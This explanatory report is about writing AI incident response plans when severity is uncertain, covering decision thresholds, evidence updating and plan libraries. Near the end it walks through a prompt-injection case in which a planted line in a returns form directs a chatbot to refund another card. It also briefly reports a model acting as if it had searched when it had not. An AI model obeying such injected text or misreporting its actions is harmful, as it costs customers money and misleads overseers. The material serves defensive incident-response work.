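# Pre-written response plans for AI incidents whose severity is uncertain at first

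## What a response plan is and why first severity estimates change

A response plan for AI incidents is a set of steps, roles and decision rights that an organisation writes down in advance for one type of incident. Security teams often call it a playbook. The practice comes from computer security, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on incidents since 1991 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). Organisations have been slower to adopt it for AI. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for a May workshop, Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wrote that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they update their plans.

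An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, whether released as a product or used internally by a company, causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an incident more narrowly, as an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment (quoted in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard".

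### An invented example

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service chatbot that decides about 4,000 refund requests a day. The retailer wrote the chatbot's instructions and connected it to the order database, but a separate AI company owns the underlying language model. At noon on a Friday, the retailer updates the chatbot, and it starts refusing some refunds that customers are owed. Nobody notices over the weekend.

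On Monday morning, complaints staff reverse five refund refusals within an hour. In the retailer's plan for wrong automated decisions, this is the *trigger*, an observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a plan or an escalation. The engineer on duty opens the plan and gives the incident a *severity level*, a rank based on actual or possible harm that sets how strongly the company responds. The retailer's scale runs from 4 (minor) to 1 (worst), and she picks 4 based on the five cases. This is a *provisional severity*, which rests on early evidence and may be revised. She also sends all refund requests to human staff, although she does not know the cause yet. This is *containment*, action that stops harm from spreading before anyone has explained it.

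By noon she has learned that the fault may date from Friday's update, and that the chatbot has decided some 12,000 requests since then. Any of those decisions could be wrong. She raises the severity to 2 and calls the head of operations. This is *escalation*, which means passing an incident to people with more authority or moving to a stronger response. The head of operations orders a *rollback*, a return to Thursday's version. In the evening the company's lawyer sends the consumer regulator a *staged report*, an incomplete notification that she will update as the investigation proceeds. The report gives 12,000 as the upper estimate of wrong decisions and leaves the cause blank.

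By Wednesday afternoon, staff have checked every decision and found that 400 were wrong. The company lowers the incident to level 3 and sends the extra staff back to their normal work, which is called a *stand-down*. If a tester had caught the faulty update on Friday morning, just before release, the company would have had a *near miss*, an event that could easily have become an incident but did not.

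The severity went from 4 to 2 to 3 in about two days, and each choice was reasonable on the evidence of the moment.

### The response cycle

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guidance, published as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3. The 2012 edition described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. According to Nelson and colleagues, that model suited a time when incidents were fairly rare, narrow and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams should often share a lesson as soon as they find it.

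Revision 3 replaces the four phases with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect run continuously and prepare for incidents. At the retailer, Govern includes the policy that lets the engineer stop the chatbot from handling refunds, Identify includes recording which outside model the chatbot depends on, and Protect includes storing Thursday's version. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. The retailer detects the fault by counting the reversals, responds by containing and reporting it, and recovers by restoring the chatbot and checking that it works. Lessons from all six functions feed an ongoing improvement step.

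The older circular model is still in use. Saul's abstract uses it, and Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guidance page for organisations that run AI, links to the 2012 edition. Nelson and colleagues advise each organisation to use whichever model suits it.

Responders assess severity at several points in the cycle, so the method builds in revision of their first estimate. They estimate the impact and scope of a suspicious event, then "review and refine" the estimate. They declare an incident by applying criteria to both the known and the assumed features of the event. They set severity and urgency in a preliminary review, then sort the incident by type and rank it against others in a more detailed one. In a later analysis, they estimate its magnitude again and validate that estimate. Nelson and colleagues call judging the risk and setting priorities "perhaps the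 most critical decision points" in the process, and say magnitude is often one of the hardest things to determine.

### What a plan contains

Revision 3 has no step-by-step procedures, because the details change too often and vary too much between organisations for one static document. Organisations write those themselves. Nobody can write a detailed procedure for every situation, so Nelson and colleagues suggest covering the most common types of incident, plus any process that staff may need urgently in an emergency. The retailer's plan might look like this:

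| Part of the plan | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff reverse five refund decisions within an hour |
| Roles | The engineer on duty leads; a lawyer and the head of operations join at level 2 |
| Decision rights | The engineer may send refund requests to staff; only the head of operations may order a rollback or take the chatbot offline |
| First actions | Move refunds to staff, save the conversation logs, count the affected customers |
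| Communications | Tell the model's supplier within two hours; update management every four hours; the lawyer contacts the regulator |
| Conditions for standing down | A finished count of wrong decisions, and 48 hours without a new one |

Decision rights deserve the most care, because a responder who knows the right action but lacks permission to take it will wait. Nelson and colleagues want the policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that leadership may keep authority over high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a US technology investor, separates the person who makes decisions during an incident from the person accountable for the response. It also has a line for naming who will revise the procedures later.

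Responders must be able to take their first actions before they know the cause of an incident. Microsoft's test of readiness is whether a team can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting for the root cause. In-Q-Tel recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment. Shutting everything off is the crudest option. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), consultants at Deloitte Italy, argue in *When the Playbook Breaks* for graduated steps, such as cutting an AI system's access to one data source within minutes while the rest of the service keeps running. For example, an engineer could stop a chatbot from issuing refunds but let it keep answering questions about delivery times.

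A response plan also needs written conditions for standing down. A software team can prove that a conventional patch works by replaying the failure, but a single clean test of an AI system proves little. Microsoft therefore advises watch periods after each stage of the repair, with explicit criteria for ending each one.

### Why early estimates of AI incidents err

Some AI incidents barely fit the legal definition of an incident in Revision 3, which centres on an occurrence that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that breaks the law or security policy. The retailer's chatbot has full authority to refuse refunds, nobody has broken in, and no data has leaked. When NIST asked for comments on securing AI agents, Anthropic and Microsoft both replied that the definition does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy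 Institute (2026). Raunak and Cihon (2026), in the NIST slides *AI Incident Management*, propose two categories, attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction, and plan separate guidance for each. An organisation that has no category for malfunction may not make a first severity estimate at all. Microsoft, in its 2026 post *Incident response for AI*, warns that staff who lack the right category will file such harms under "other" and lose the signal.

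Developers also cannot see some of the harm their systems cause. Monitoring software that counts errors cannot distinguish a wrong refusal from a correct one, since in both cases the chatbot returned a well-formed answer. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used Microsoft's own records up to February 2024, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents, against 13.7% for other cloud services. Nearly half of those AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may partly reflect how new they were. A later Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), found that monitors caught about 74% of 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025. But most of those were server errors, which monitors catch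 best, so the figure is weak evidence that monitors would catch fluent wrong answers.

Monitors can also make first severity estimates too high by reporting incidents when nothing has happened. Chen and colleagues put the false-alarm rate for monitor-reported incidents at 11.0% in generative AI and 3.8% elsewhere.

Even after a developer correctly identifies an error, its severity depends on who asked and what they did next, and the developer rarely knows either. Microsoft compares inaccurate medical information with inaccurate trivia, where the same fault in the same model has very different consequences.

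Scale is the largest source of error in early severity estimates. A service with 10 million conversations a day and a failure rate of 0.1% has 10,000 failures a day. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations should expect to find one failure. If she finds exactly one, she can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is between about 0.0025% and 0.56%, or between 250 and 56,000 failures a day. On most severity scales, that range would cover more than one level.

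Rare failures are worse still, because testing before release mostly misses them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers safely throughout a small trial but reveals dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of it appearing is a little under 10%, yet the service above would produce one such failure a day on average.

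Their study also shows how wrong a well-equipped developer's forecasts can be. They took the opening turns of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, counted the misbehaviour to forecast its rate, and compared the forecast with the rate after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst was 21 times too low, with 1.7 cases forecast per 100,000 conversations and 35.2 found. The behaviour was minor (the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search), and the team traced most of the error to differences between the test set-up and the live product. An engineer in the first hour of an incident has neither the large sample nor the months that the team had.

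AI failures can also be hard to reproduce, because the same prompt can give a bad answer today and a good one tomorrow. If a prompt fails once in a thousand attempts, an engineer who repeats it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may well close the complaint as a mistake by the customer. Meghnagi and colleagues conclude that investigators cannot count on reproducing the failure and have to reconstruct events from saved logs. However, Microsoft notes that AI products often keep minimal records to protect privacy, which leaves responders with less evidence.

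The last difficulty is that no single party holds all the evidence. The retailer has the complaints, the orders and the instructions it wrote for the chatbot. The model's maker knows what it changed in the model and whether other customers have seen the same fault. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. They describe a support agent that gives good advice until a limit on database requests stops it from seeing a customer's order history, after which it sometimes gives generic advice. The model's maker would see what looks like a weak model and the retailer a careless one, and neither would guess the cause without the other's records. Chen and colleagues likewise found that one symptom could have several causes. Forecasts by the model's maker may not help the retailer much either.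 Williams and colleagues left out traffic from business customers and traffic through the programming interface, which a retailer's chatbot would normally use to reach a model.

### New facts and a growing incident

A severity estimate can rise because responders learn more about what has already happened, or because more is happening. A rough formula keeps the two apart:

failures so far = failure rate × decisions per day × days since the fault began

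For the retailer that is about 3.3% × 4,000 × 3, or 400 wrong refusals. The estimate went from five to a possible 12,000 and back down to 400, but the true number stayed the same from Monday morning because the engineer had already stopped the chatbot from handling refunds. After that, the estimate changed only because of new facts about the failure rate. Had she left the chatbot running, the true number would have grown by about 130 a day.

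Containment stops an incident from growing, and an audit of past decisions corrects the estimated failure rate, but neither does both. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who search only superficially for other affected systems may underestimate an incident and let it continue unseen on those systems.

A rise in complaints on Monday may come from new refusals or from customers who were refused on Friday and are only now writing in. Sorting the cases by the date of the refusal instead of the date of the complaint usually shows which.

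The failure rate can also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's time in service than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions during service make this comparison less reliable. A fix can also make things worse. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that each fix to an AI system may alter its behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas, so they advise rerunning a standing set of tests after every change.

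An incident's severity is separate from progress on its repair. At Facebook, according to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), an incident's level recorded its worst point, and engineers never lowered it to reflect progress on the repair. A company can send most of its responders home while the record still shows a top-level incident.

An engineer with a provisional severity estimate and several plans has to decide which plan fits an incident she only partly understands, and when to escalate, knowing that the estimate will probably change. The people who write the plans should want to know whether following them reduces harm compared with capable people improvising. The field has little evidence on this so far. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists playbooks that organisations have validated in operation among the things researchers could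 still produce.

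## How to decide before the severity is known

An engineer can make a sound decision about an incident before she knows how bad it is, provided she can roughly estimate three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is severe, *L* the net harm that acting now prevents if it is severe, and *C* the cost of acting now if it is not. Acting gains L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p, so its average gain is

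pL − (1 − p)C

which is above zero whenever

p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold for acting. It does not contain p, so the people who write a response plan can calculate it before an incident, and the engineer then has only p to estimate.

Suppose the retailer installs a monitor after its trouble with wrong refusals. The monitor compares the chatbot's refund decisions with past human ones whenever someone changes the chatbot's instructions. If it raises an alert, the engineer can send refund requests to staff for a day, at a cost of $5,000 in overtime. If the change contains a severe fault, this prevents $200,000 of harm, net of the overtime. In units of $5,000, C is 1 and L is 40, so the threshold for acting is a 1/41 chance of a severe fault, or about 2.4%.

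### The cost-loss model

The rule comes from weather forecasting, where it helps people decide whether to protect crops, flights or building sites. *Predictability and economic value* traces it back to 1922 work by the meteorologist Ångström. Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, gives the usual form, in which a user should protect when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. The denominator there is L rather than C + L because L means the whole loss from unprotected bad weather, before subtracting the C that a user who protects pays whatever the weather. The retailer's whole loss would be 41 units and its net loss 40, so both forms give 1/41.

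Doctors use the same threshold to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Pauker and Kassirer published the first derivation in 1975, according to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025).

Thresholds of a few percent are ordinary in both weather forecasting and medicine. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, gives ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. Dominitz and Manski mention an American guideline that recommends considering preventive medication when a patient's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%.

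### Revising p as evidence arrives

The easiest way to update p is to work in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the evidence turns up in severe incidents divided by how often it turns up in harmless ones.

Suppose 1% of changes to the chatbot contain a severe fault. The monitor raises an alert for 80% of these faulty changes and 5% of harmless ones. After an alert, the engineer has two further checks. In the *replay*, she runs old refund requests with known answers through the chatbot. In the *audit*, a clerk reads a sample of the day's refusals. Each check clears 90% of harmless changes and 20% of severe faults.

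| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a severe fault | p | Decision (threshold 2.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change, no alert yet | none | 1 to 99 | 1.0% | Leave the chatbot running |
| The monitor raises an alert | 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 | 16 to 99 | 13.9% | Contain: send refunds to staff |
| The replay finds nothing | 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22 | 3.6 to 99 | 3.5% | Stay contained |
| The audit finds nothing | 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22 | 0.8 to 99 | 0.8% | Stand down |

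If the replay had found a problem, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.80 / 0.10, or 8, and p would have risen to 56%.

The decision to contain after the alert is much less sensitive to errors in the retailer's 1% figure for severe faults than the decision to stand down after the audit. Containing is right as long as more than about 0.16% of changes have a severe fault, so the 1% figure could be six times too high without changing the decision. Standing down is right only if fewer than about 3.1% of changes have one.

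The decision to stand down also relies on the two checks failing independently. If the clerk judges refusals against the same outdated refund policy that produced the replay's "known answers", the audit will tend to repeat the replay's mistakes. If the audit misses more than about 63% of the severe faults that the replay missed, p stays above the threshold and the engineer should keep the staff on.

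A fault that seldom shows up requires far more clean evidence than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same kind of loss ratio to releasing a model. A regulator who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, would need at least 915 clean trials if an unsafe model does harm once in 100 attempts. The minimum rises to 92,097 if it does harm once in 10,000 attempts.

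### Acting on alerts that are mostly false

After 2,000 changes, the retailer should expect 20 severe faults. The monitor catches 16 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so 86% of its alerts are false. Acting on all 115 alerts costs 99 units in needless overtime and prevents 640 units of harm. Because L is 40 times C, acting on every alert is worthwhile even with nearly 40 false alarms for each real one.

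*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies a cost-loss calculation to Aesop's fable. Responding to an alarm costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour at $10 an hour, while losing three sheep at $200 each costs $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf even if he thinks the chance of a wolf is only 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers stopped responding when the false-alarm rate was about 67%.

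*Learning Burst-Aware Early Warning Models for Capacity Stress under AI Workload Surges* (2026) describes a data-centre system that warns of overloads. At an alert threshold of 0.1, the system caught 91.4% of overloads, but nearly half of its alerts were false. The designers accepted this because a response such as pausing background jobs does little harm compared with an outage.

### Choosing between responses

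The formula compares acting with doing nothing, which can mislead an engineer who has a less disruptive response available. Suppose she could also take the whole chatbot offline. That causes 6 units of harm if the alert is false, because customers with delivery questions get no answers either, and prevents 42 if it is true. Compared with doing nothing, going offline makes sense when p exceeds 6/48, or 12.5%, and this alert's p is 13.9%. But sending refunds to staff already prevents 40 of those 42 units. Going offline instead prevents only 2 more units if the alert is true and causes 5 more if it is false, so it makes sense only when p exceeds 5/7, or 71%.

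Plan writers should compare each response with the next milder one. Cheap, reversible responses then have very low thresholds. If holding back refusal messages for two hours costs $100 and would prevent $20,000 of harm if the fault is severe, its threshold is 0.5%. That is below the 1% of changes that contain a severe fault, so the retailer should do it after every change, even without an alert.

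The same reasoning extends to more than two severity levels. Thompson includes a cost table for a building site with five levels of rain and five of protection. Full protection costs a third of the worst possible loss whatever the weather. The lightest protection costs under 1% of that loss but saves almost nothing in a downpour. If the chance of dry weather is 40%, of a downpour 30%, and of each level in between 10%, the second-strongest protection is cheapest on average, even though dry weather is the most likely outcome.

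An engineer who responds only to the likeliest severity level would leave the site unprotected. In Thompson's analysis, a forecaster who announces only the likeliest weather is in effect assuming that protection costs half as much as the loss it would prevent. For most severe incidents, protection costs far less than that.

### When waiting is worth it

Waiting for more evidence is useful only if the evidence could change the decision. *DECIDE-Lab*, a 2026 framework for choosing laboratory tests, states this as a formal proposition. After the retailer's alert, the replay alone couldn't change the engineer's decision. She would contain the incident even if the replay found nothing, because p would still be 3.5%, which is above the threshold. She therefore has no reason to let the chatbot keep refusing refunds until the replay finishes. The replay is still worth running because, together with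 the audit, it can bring p below the threshold.

The responder should usually contain the incident first and check its severity afterwards. If overtime and harm both build up by the hour, the expected loss from an hour of containment is smaller than from an hour of exposure as long as the probability that the incident is severe stays above the break-even point. Waiting can be better only when containment causes a loss that standing down will not reverse.

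Suppose the retailer owes the full $5,000 the moment it calls staff in, and a severe fault does its harm evenly over an eight-hour day. Containing at once wastes 0.86 units on average, since 86% of alerts are false. If the engineer instead runs both checks first, and contains unless both come back clean, the average loss is 0.39 units plus any harm done while she checks. Checking first is better only if the checks take less than about 9% of the day, or 43 minutes.

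*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) studies a similar problem in weather forecasting. An organiser can cancel a Saturday event on Thursday, or wait for Friday's better forecast and pay a higher fee if she cancels then. On Thursday she needs two probabilities: the chance that Friday's forecast will make her cancel, and the chance of bad weather if it does not. She uses them to work out the average cost of waiting, then compares it with Thursday's fee. If Friday's fee were no higher than Thursday's, she should always wait. In tests on real temperature forecasts, this rule led to better decisions overall than three simpler rules, though the best simple rule beat it in some settings. An engineer handling an AI incident has a harder decision, because the incident may do damage while she waits.

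Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early. L should count only the harm that acting now prevents and that nobody could repair later. The retailer can pay a wrongly refused refund next week, but it cannot take back customers' home addresses once the chatbot has given them to strangers. If such a leak put L at 400, the threshold would fall to 0.25%. The engineer in the table, still at 0.8% after two clean checks, would then have to keep containment in place and find a third check to run.

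Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives *quasi-option value*. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher, who in 1974 studied development that could permanently damage the environment. In most AI incidents, quasi-option value is a reason to contain the system, since a paused chatbot can resume tomorrow. It is also a reason to delay responses that nobody can undo, such as deleting a model or the logs that might explain the fault. In the climate examples of *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when evidence arrives quickly and the climate changes slowly. Slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping favour early action.

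### Deadlines that default to action

At any given moment in an incident, another ten minutes of checking can seem harmless, so a responder who keeps making that choice can check for hours without ever deciding to wait that long. A plan can prevent this by setting a time at which responders must contain the incident unless their checks have already resolved the doubt. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, under which responders to the most severe alerts pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Emergency action levels at nuclear plants are a related device that uses preset readings instead of a deadline.

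The plan still depends on judgement, but the people who write it make that judgement in advance, when they choose the deadline and define what counts as resolving the doubt. For the retailer, a sensible rule would be "send refunds to staff 40 minutes after the alert unless the replay and the audit have both come back clean". One clean check would leave p at 3.5%, so a plan that accepted a single check would end containment too early.

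A fixed deadline is a crude rule, though. The retailer's 40-minute limit is based on harm building up evenly over eight hours. A fault that leaks addresses could do all its damage in the first five minutes, so the plan for that kind of incident should have no waiting period. A deadline also gives responders a reason to rush the check that would let them avoid a pause, and a hurried check misses more than 20% of severe faults. The engineer should still be free to act before the deadline, or the longest permitted delay will become the usual one.

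### Nobody knows p or L in a new kind of incident

The retailer knew that 1% of its changes went badly wrong, but a company facing a type of incident it has never seen has no such record. Even trained people with good records estimate badly. In one study, 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after a test result. The threshold is also exactly right only if the probabilities are well calibrated, as *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) notes. For road icing, this means that ice forms on about 10% of the nights that get a 10% forecast.

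Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, who reanalysed that study, suggest in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (2024) that a doctor who cannot put a figure on harm should calculate (1 − p)/p, which is how many times worse under-treating must be than over-treating before treatment makes sense. For a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them, the ratio is about 16. They doubt that a missed treatment is 16 times worse, and advise watching her. For the engineer with a 13.9% alert, responding makes sense if ignoring a severe fault is more than about six times as bad as a day of needless overtime, which she can judge without a figure for L. After the first clean check the ratio rises to 28, which is harder to judge by feel.

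That still requires a value for p, but *minimax regret* can be used without one. Regret is how much worse a decision turned out than the best available decision would have, and the rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. If the engineer ignores a severe fault, her regret is 40, and if she contains a harmless one, it is 1, so with no idea of p she should contain the fault. If she knows only that p lies within some range, Dominitz and Manski show that she should contain the fault when the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. She should therefore contain it if the range is 0 to 6%, which has a midpoint of 3%, but not if the range is 0 to 4%, which has a midpoint of 2%.

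They add that the rule splits identical cases if a planner may treat them differently. With a range of 0 to 5% and harm proportional to the number of requests, the retailer would send about half of its refund requests to staff. That also seems a good idea because comparing the two halves would soon show whether the chatbot was at fault.

With no information about p, minimax regret recommends containment for every suspicion, however weak, as long as L is larger than C. If the retailer ignored its own records and contained after every change, over 100 changes it would spend 99 units on needless overtime to prevent 40 units of harm. A range for p helps less than it seems to, because the recommendation depends on its upper end, which is what people know least about in a new kind of incident. The rule is reasonable for the first hours of an unfamiliar incident, but a company should drop it once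 it has any record to go on.

Milder caution costs much less. Thompson tested a tactic for users who cannot afford a run of losses, in which they protect at a lower forecast probability than the formula requires. His table for Seattle covers 915 rain forecasts made 36 hours ahead. For a user whose protection costs 40% of the loss, the ordinary rule gave 99 needless precautions and 122 unprotected wet days. Acting at a 25% forecast instead gave 181 needless precautions and 79 unprotected wet days. By his figures, the cautious user's total cost was only about 3% higher. Mistakes close to the threshold cost little in either direction, so a rough guess at p does less harm there.

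An incident of a kind that nobody has listed is harder to plan for. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, add an unnamed "residual" possibility to the list. They give it a weight between 0 and 1, which does not have to behave like a probability, and set limits on how good or bad its outcome could be. For an incident plan, that would mean writing down the worst loss an unlisted incident might cause and giving that loss some weight in decisions. They do not yet know whether real decision makers find this useful, and the limits are still guesses.

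### Responders who stop listening

The formula treats each alert separately, but the same people answer all of them. An engineer who has dealt with six false alarms for every real one may begin to skip the replay or mute the monitor. Roulston and Smith added this effect to the weather model by having a smaller share of people act on warnings as more of the warnings are false.

When false alarms reduce compliance, the best warning threshold rises well above the cost-loss ratio (C/L). In one version of the model, with a C/L of 1% and users who are moderately intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it cuts expected costs by more than half compared with warning at 1%. In another version, where compliance falls off faster, the best threshold for a cheap precaution is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for its early warnings of severe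 weather. The savings shrink to under 5% when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms. These results come from a model of the public, and Roulston and Smith say that the real link between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. On-call engineers may tolerate more false alarms before they stop responding, because responding is their job.

The retailer can still estimate roughly how much alert fatigue would make a stricter monitor the better choice. A stricter monitor might catch only 50% of severe faults but raise false alarms on only 1% of harmless changes. If the engineers act on every alert, the retailer's more sensitive monitor gains 541 units over 2,000 changes and the strict one gains 380. If they act on 90% of the strict monitor's alerts, the sensitive monitor is better only if they act on at least 63% of its alerts. A company should use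 its own logs to measure the share of alerts its engineers act on, because plan authors tend to assume it is 100%.

Automation removes part of the problem because software can take a minor, reversible step when p reaches 1% or 2% without waking anybody, and page a person only when p is higher or the step is disruptive. The data-centre system can tolerate so many false alerts partly because pausing a background job barely inconveniences anyone.

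### Containment that harms users

C is often larger than the company's own expenses. Suppose the retailer also sells prescription medicines, and some customers rely on the chatbot for urgent refills at night. If taking it offline causes a loss of 20 units, mostly through harm to those customers, and the whole loss from a severe fault is still 41, the threshold becomes 20/41, or 49%. Because 13.9% is below that threshold, the engineer should leave the refill service running and look for a narrower step, such as moving only refunds to staff.

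Containment can do more harm than good even when nobody depends on the system. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors for robot-control models, where an alarm makes the robot stop and start again. On one model, the monitor caught 88% of failures but had a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, and stopping did more harm than good at any rate above 1.01%. On a second model, the false-alarm rate was 7.04% and the threshold was 0.45%. Part of the reason is that alarms on real failures came late, at step 133 on average, when the failed attempt had already used up much of its time. False alarms came at about step 62 and threw away work that was going well. The designers had tuned the monitor to a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, a conventional-looking target that did not account for the losses from stopping.

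The company that chooses C and L bears the lost revenue from a pause, but much of the harm from a severe incident may fall on customers or strangers. A company that counts only its own losses will overstate C relative to L and set its thresholds too high. For example, if the retailer bore a quarter of the loss from wrong refusals and counted only that share, its threshold would be about 10% instead of 2.4%, and an engineer following it would put the chatbot back into service after the first clean check.

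## Published plan libraries and how an incident is matched to a plan

An engineer who has decided to contain an incident still has to pick a plan, and several published libraries have plans she can copy. Most of these sample plans are organized by cause, which helps with the repair, but in the first hour the cause is often what she knows least about.

### Deployment corrections, 2023

Until 2023, researchers had published very little on what a developer should do if a released AI model turned out to be dangerous, though they had published a good deal on testing models before release. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed measures that limit access to a model already in use. They wrote for developers of the most capable models, but a retailer can apply much the same measures to its chatbot.

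| Deployment correction | Example from O'Brien and colleagues | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular users or groups | Block one abusive account |
| Limit frequency | Cap the outputs a model can produce per hour | Cap refund requests per customer |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs | Take away the chatbot's refund tool |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications | Stop answering questions about medicines |
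| Shut down | Withdraw the model from the market, or destroy it | Take the chatbot offline |

A developer can combine these measures to suit the threat. For example, output filters can block dangerous biological designs, and a cap on how often people use the model can slow the mass production of misinformation.

The last row mixes withdrawal, which a developer can reverse, with destruction, which is final. A plan should list them separately.

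O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposal to models that customers reach through an interface the developer controls. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone can run a copy, and most of the restrictions they propose are unenforceable. Even when the developer has control, customers may depend on the model, so contracts should give advance permission for corrections, and customers should know what they will use instead.

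The process around the corrections has four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The developer identifies threats, sets triggers, builds the tools for restricting access and decides who may use them.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff collect data on how the model behaves and how people use it, and pass worrying cases to decision makers.
3. **Execution.** The developer applies a correction, informs regulators and customers, and moves dependent customers to their fallback.
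4. **Recovery and follow-up.** Engineers repair the model and restore service, and the lessons go back into the earlier stages.

In a hypothetical case, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send its model each hour, which suddenly makes tools that let the model work on its own for long stretches practical. Journalists then discover that agents built on the model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country, and other agents are found stealing American chip secrets. The company follows its plan for cases where users extend a model's abilities in dangerous new ways. It restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had approved beforehand, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other restrictions.

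The company could slow the agents down without knowing who was directing them. Its plan covered both propaganda and espionage, but a plan that broad leaves the people on duty with the hard choice of which limit to apply and to whom. The case is invented, so it illustrates the process but is not evidence that the process works.

### The libraries of 2025

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a template and six sample playbooks. The coalition is a project of OASIS, a technical standards body. The template has six parts: the type of incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity, containment steps, eradication and recovery, and a communication plan with messages approved in advance.

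Suppose the retailer uses the template to write a plan for *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants text that an AI system reads as data and then obeys as an instruction. Someone sends the retailer a returns form with a hidden line telling the chatbot to refund a different bank card. The plan might run like this:

1. **Trigger.** The chatbot issues a refund in a conversation where the customer never asked for one, and a monitor raises an alert.
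2. **Severity.** The engineer finds two such refunds. The coalition also advises looking at the "blast radius", which is how far the fault could reach, and at legal exposure. She therefore checks what else the chatbot could do with the same permissions, and finds that it can also change delivery addresses.
3. **Containment.** She disables the refund and address tools, blocks messages that contain the hidden line, and has staff approve anything that costs money.
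4. **Eradication and recovery.** The team traces how the text got in and removes every stored copy, including any in the chatbot's memory of past conversations, where it could start the trouble again. They replace the chatbot's access keys and test it before switching the tools back on.
5. **Communication.** Staff send the prepared messages to the two customers whose accounts the attacker used.
6. **Closure.** The team holds a review that does not look for someone to blame, and gives each improvement an owner and a deadline.

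The coalition also gives a sample table of decision rights. When a model has to be taken offline, an engineer does the work, the incident commander (the person leading the response) is accountable, the legal team is consulted and the communications team is informed. "Consulted" usually means asked before the decision, so a cautious engineer may leave a harmful system running at night until a lawyer answers. A company that copies the table should add that nobody has to wait for legal advice before taking a reversible step.

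The coalition formats its plans in CACAO, an OASIS standard for machine-readable playbooks. CACAO classifies playbooks by purpose, such as detection, investigation, mitigation or notification, and the coalition maps each type to the activities it covers. A CACAO playbook is a series of steps, each of which can be a single action, run other steps in parallel, branch on a condition or start another playbook. Software can carry out some steps, such as revoking an access key, and leave others to a person.

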